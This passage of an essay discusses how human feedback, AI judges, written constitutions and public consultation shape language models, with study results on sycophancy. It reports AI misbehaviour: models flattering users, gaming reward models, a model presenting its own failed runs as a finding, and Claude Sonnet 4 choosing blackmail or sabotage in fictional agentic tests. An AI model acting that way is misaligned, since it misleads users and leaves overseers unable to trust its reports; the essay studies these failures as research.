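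Even if a model has no intentions, the company that develops it does. In 2022 a company could plausibly say it didn't know that ratings reward agreement, but it no longer can after Sharma's study, and certainly not after the GPT-4o update. A company that keeps training on approval without checking for flattery is negligent, even if it doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

Flattery also affects autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. The woman asked about her plan because she wanted to make the decision well. If the chatbot doesn't tell her that the plan leaves out rent, she decides without the information she asked for. She has reason to complain even if the café succeeds, because the chatbot treated her question as a request for comfort.

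A thumbs-up records how a user felt when she read the answer, before she could know whether it was any good. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in "Death" (1970) that a man whose friends betray him behind his back has suffered a misfortune even if he never finds out. A user can likewise lose something by receiving false praise and never learn of it. Feeling understood may even make the problem harder to notice. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that in people with AI-related delusions, this feeling may strengthen the chatbot's influence on their beliefs. This is a hypothesis about a vulnerable group and may not apply to ordinary users.

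Agreeable answers do not always wrong people. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam knows that the reply is meant to encourage them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users may also discount a chatbot's praise, which would leave newcomers most exposed. If a chatbot's agreement leads a user not to apologize to a friend, the friend has a separate complaint, having neither used the chatbot nor rated its answer.

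### Whether better feedback would help

Defenders of human feedback can reply that people also penalise flattery, especially when they are looking for it. Sharma and colleagues offer some support for this, as Claude 2's reward model chose less sycophantic answers when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversations it was scoring. However, they were instructing a reward model rather than people. A direct test would give labellers the same answers with and without a warning about flattery.

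Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that how developers collect feedback may matter a good deal. They checked three collections of comparisons to see whether people preferred the more agreeable answer. The last column covers cases where the user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter.

| Collection | Who chose | Lead of more agreeable answers overall | Lead when the user was wrong |
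|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website, judging answers to their own prompts | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid participants in five countries | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who chose between the answers or what they were told. But it suggests that votes from a model's own users need particular care, which fits OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings.

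Better-informed labellers should help with errors that labellers can't catch just by being wary. Wen and colleagues' models improved when they were rewarded for real correctness, which shows how much a developer could gain. Giving labellers more time may not be enough. One of the reward models in the study learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and training against it still raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, from 41 to 65 per cent. Labellers also need relevant knowledge and ways to check answers, such as running many tests or looking up a source. AI tools could do some of this checking.

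Developers could also wait to ask for feedback until users have seen the results of the advice. A café owner, for example, can judge the advice much better after paying the first month's rent. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, approximated this by simulating the consequences of a chatbot's advice and collecting feedback afterwards. In their tests, people achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied with the resulting model than with one trained on immediate feedback. Real delays would be harder to use, because many users wouldn't reply and other things would have influenced the outcome. Developers would also have to ask about the outcome. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the affirming chatbot as more helpful throughout, so asking later how helpful it was would have changed little.

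A more radical reply is that preference training isn't the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

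In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models. Even base models shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted further if it came from a professor. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user merely objected, but this behaviour appeared in every version with further training. Sycophancy therefore seems to come partly from the web text and partly from later training.

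This moves some of the blame from labellers to the developers who choose the example answers. Human approval may still be part of the cause, because other models now write many of those examples, and people's ratings may have shaped those models. The reward is also part of the problem if it fails to remove sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, wherever it came from.

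## Replacing human raters with AI judges, written principles or public input

Developers who don't want to depend on labellers' approval have three main alternatives. They can have another model compare the answers, guide that model with written principles, and ask members of the public to help write the principles. Each can spare people tedious or upsetting work. But human judgement still shapes the results through the judging model's training, the wording of the principles and the choice of whom to consult.

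### How an AI judge compares answers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave the language model PaLM 2 a Reddit post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. They took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token and scaled them to add up to one, so 0.54 and 0.06 would become 0.9 and 0.1. They trained a reward model on these scaled probabilities instead of people's choices, then followed the usual RLHF procedure.

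The order of the answers affected the judge's choice, especially with smaller models, so the researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, each answer averages 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference.

People then compared the trained models with one that had only learned from examples. They preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback 71 per cent of the time and summaries from the model trained on human feedback 73 per cent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. People rated 88 per cent of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76 per cent after human feedback and 64 per cent before either kind of training. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than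 a tenth as much as human labels.

Some later results are less favourable. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Archit Sharma, Keh and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit came from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the example answers. When the stronger model wrote the examples, imitating them worked better than the existing AI feedback methods. The advantage in helpfulness that Banerjee and colleagues found for AI-generated data, described earlier, held mainly on small budgets.

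### What agreement with people can hide

The largest version of PaLM 2 agreed with the human labeller on 78 per cent of summaries, and the smallest on 63 per cent. Lee and colleagues note that labellers agreed with one another 73 to 77 per cent of the time. However, they tested the models only on comparisons where the labeller had been confident, which probably made agreement easier.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by always choosing the answer most people prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of labellers prefer answer A. Two labellers picked at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks A will agree with a random labeller 70 per cent of the time. The judge looks more reliable than a person, but the training data it produces omits the preference of the other 30 per cent.

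Training on the judge's probabilities avoids some of this loss. But a probability of 0.7 for A describes the model's uncertainty about its next token, so someone has to check it against real people's preferences before treating it as the share of people who prefer A.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to predict each person's judgements instead of the average. They collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, then gave AI judges up to eight of a person's past judgements and asked them to predict new ones. This raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge given no information about the person. The annotators' spoken explanations of their choices helped most, while records of how they had used the interface often made the predictions worse. Companies therefore have little reason to track labellers' on-screen behaviour, at least for this purpose.

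People who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to predict. Simulated labellers may therefore be least accurate for the people whose views are already outvoted when training pools everyone's ratings. They also raise a new question of consent, because a company could keep using an imitation of someone's judgement after it had stopped paying them. Labellers should be able to refuse to be simulated without losing ordinary work.

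### Judges that prefer their own work

AI judges share some of people's weaknesses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each rated the padded answer higher about 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9 per cent of the time.

Making models more capable doesn't seem to remove every bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it.

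The research group Epoch AI found the same preference in November 2026. As Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the group gave six leading models tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, which suggests what such a judge might miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limits so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. These were a research group's office tasks rather than preference comparisons, but a judge that can't detect this mistake in its own work may well reward it in another model's.

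A bias in a single AI judge can do more damage than the same bias in one of many human labellers, because the judge applies it to every comparison, while different labellers' biases partly cancel out. Training can then turn a slight bias into a strong one, as in the café example. If the trained model judges its successor, it can pass the bias on. Using judges from several companies would help, though not with biases they all learned from the same web text.

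Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback can transfer a judge's biases to the model being trained and amplify them. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic combined an AI judge with a list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI judge compared pairs of answers, using one of 16 principles picked at random each time.

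The AI judge made about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness, while people made about 135,000 on helpfulness. The AI therefore did the work most likely to upset labellers, although people had already written about 42,000 of the harmful requests.

Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, which they can't do with a standard that exists only in labellers' heads. Under one principle, the AI judge had to pick the "less harmful" answer and choose what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful, and that these virtues can conflict. If someone asks whether it is safe to sleep off an overdose, for example, a blunt order to call an ambulance is better than a polite discussion.

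How a written principle applies in each case depends on how the judging model interprets words such as "harmful", which it learned from web text and earlier human feedback. The number of principles on each topic also sets unstated priorities. If three of 16 principles concerned rudeness and one concerned privacy, a random draw would select a principle about rudeness three times as often as the one about privacy. Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify which objective should take priority when two conflict, and often leave it unclear who chose the objectives.

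Written principles don't stop a model from exploiting its reward either. When Anthropic trained a model too long on the AI judge's preferences, it began adding stock phrases to its answers, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Training on reasons

Anthropic's current constitution explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and the company uses it both to produce training text and to judge answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training changes behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data. They put a model in charge of a fictional task and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time on average.

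| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model declining similar opportunities | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of those examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

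The advice examples are the most interesting because they were effective even though they were the least like the test. In them, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text written to resemble the test. The model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader set of automated audits, whereas training on near-copies of the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour in those audits.

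In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models misbehaved largely because nearly all their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which taught them little about acting on their own with software tools. When the researchers selected examples using their RLHF reward model's scores, the result was even worse than the 15 per cent in the table. The findings fit Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' complaint that a comparison leaves out the reasons for a choice.

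Most of the moral instruction, however, came from a model. Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19 per cent. Anthropic's staff wrote the principles, and the instruction reflected Claude's interpretation of them. Labellers had little part in writing or interpreting the principles.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more cautious. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who reported the methods that had worked best and whose own first attempt didn't generalise. They also found that a model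 could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

A published constitution is therefore evidence of what a company wants, but only tests can show how closely the model follows it. An AI judge's written explanations also need to be treated with caution, because they may leave out what decided its choice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

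### Asking the public for principles

A company can ask the public what the rules should be instead of leaving them to a few employees. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment of this kind by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

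The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that had support in both. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It emphasized impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's did, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions in a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

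The researchers still made many of the decisions. They wrote the first statements as examples, removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, set the level of support a statement needed, and reworded the ones they kept for training. Requiring support from both groups was a sensible way to find common ground, but it excluded the questions on which people disagreed most. For instance, participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The trained model must still answer questions where the two conflict, and the public gave it no guidance on them.

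For *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those that would follow from its Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI used an AI judge to produce the Model Spec rankings, so where the public appeared to disagree with the rules depended partly on how the judge interpreted them.

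The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. It rejected a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass political targeting, and said that allowing erotica for adults needed more work first. Both decisions may be right, but they show that participants were advising OpenAI, since a body with authority in Coyne's sense could have insisted on the changes.

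Both consultations gave ordinary people more influence over general rules than labellers normally have, and neither required anyone to read thousands of answers. But their samples were small: 1,000 people would include about ten from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Anthropic's sample also included only Americans.

### Labellers who lose the work

AI judges can protect people from disturbing material, but replacing only some of the human work may make the remaining jobs worse. Suppose a company has 100,000 answers to check, of which 5,000 are disturbing. An AI judge handles 90,000, including 1,000 of the disturbing ones, and passes the hardest 10,000 to people. People then read 4,000 disturbing answers instead of 5,000, but these make up 40 per cent of their work instead of 5 per cent. If the company cuts its labellers' hours in proportion to the number of answers they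 check, those who stay will see eight times as much disturbing material per hour. The company should therefore limit each person's exposure as well as the total.

Labellers who are replaced by an AI judge lose their pay. At five minutes each, 90,000 comparisons take 7,500 hours, or nearly four full-time jobs for a year. Saving a job isn't a good reason to keep someone reading descriptions of child abuse when a model can do the work adequately. But the labellers' earlier choices may have helped train the judge that replaces them, and they lose income from a change that saves the developer money. The developer arguably owes them notice, pay for the hours it promised, and continued treatment for anyone the work made ill.

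Replacing human raters with AI judges can also make the remaining human labour harder to see. Chalkidis argues that when companies stop disclosing how they collect human feedback, they obscure the people who still provide it. A company that says its model learned from AI feedback should also say who wrote the prompts, labelled the judge's training data and checked the judge.

### Dividing the work between people and models

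Lee and colleagues found that pooling human and AI comparisons brought no improvement over human ones alone. Choosing which comparisons to give to people seems to work better. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained software to predict where human labels would help a reward model most. The resulting mixtures produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

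A developer can also use a small human sample to correct a large number of AI judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work by Xia and colleagues on combining the two. A simple version estimates how often people would prefer one kind of answer:

corrected rate = AI judge's rate on all cases + (people's rate − AI judge's rate on the cases both judged)

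Suppose an AI judge prefers masked slurs in 64 per cent of 100,000 comparisons. People also judge a random 500 of these and prefer masking in 55 per cent, while the judge prefers it in 65 per cent of the same 500. Subtracting this ten-point gap from the judge's overall rate gives a corrected rate of 54 per cent. If people and the judge disagree on about a quarter of the 500, the margin of error is about four percentage points. This corrects the average but doesn't show which of the other 99,500 judgements are wrong, and an average can still hide a small group's view.

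If people reviewed only the cases where the AI judge is unsure, they would miss its confident mistakes, so they also need to review a random sample of the rest.

People can also work with an AI critic that points out possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that people working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs in computer code than the critic did alone. Critics are therefore a promising way to catch errors that labellers miss, such as a spreadsheet formula that leaves out the rent.

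They are riskier when the question has no checkable answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, the researchers secretly assigned the agent one of two defensible options at random, and the agent argued honestly for it. The analysts followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

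Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if experts defer this much on their own subject, a labeller who reads an AI critic's view of assisted dying before giving an opinion may mostly repeat it. On contested questions, people should give one judgement before seeing the criticism and another afterwards, and the developer should keep both.

### Questions that still need people

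The case for human judgement is weakest where someone can check the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. But each fault already had a benchmark, so people had already decided what would count as sycophantic or deceptive. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from work where people can't reliably tell whether an automated researcher has made a mistake.

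The table applies the same distinction to judgements of a model's answers.

| Question | What an AI judge can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program work? | Run tests and look for faults | Decide what the program is for |
| Does this answer follow company policy? | Judge most cases | Settle unclear wording and check a sample |
| Is this drug dose safe? | Compare the answer with medical sources | Have experts set the standard and answer for it |
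| Would this joke offend people in Kenya? | Predict their reaction | Ask Kenyans, and ask again as opinions change |
| Should the model tell the joke? | Set out the arguments | Decide, with a say for those it affects |

The last two questions require human input for different reasons. An AI judge's prediction about Kenyans could be accurate, but the only way to check is to ask some of them. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle the last question, because people can have a claim to take part in a decision even if others could predict their vote. They may also change their minds after hearing from others.

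Cost is a poor excuse for leaving the public out. Paying 1,000 people $25 each for an hour's deliberation would cost $25,000, a twentieth of the typical data contract that Lambert describes. Recruitment, translation and further rounds of discussion would add to this, but a developer needs far fewer people to settle a contested rule than to label every answer the rule applies to.
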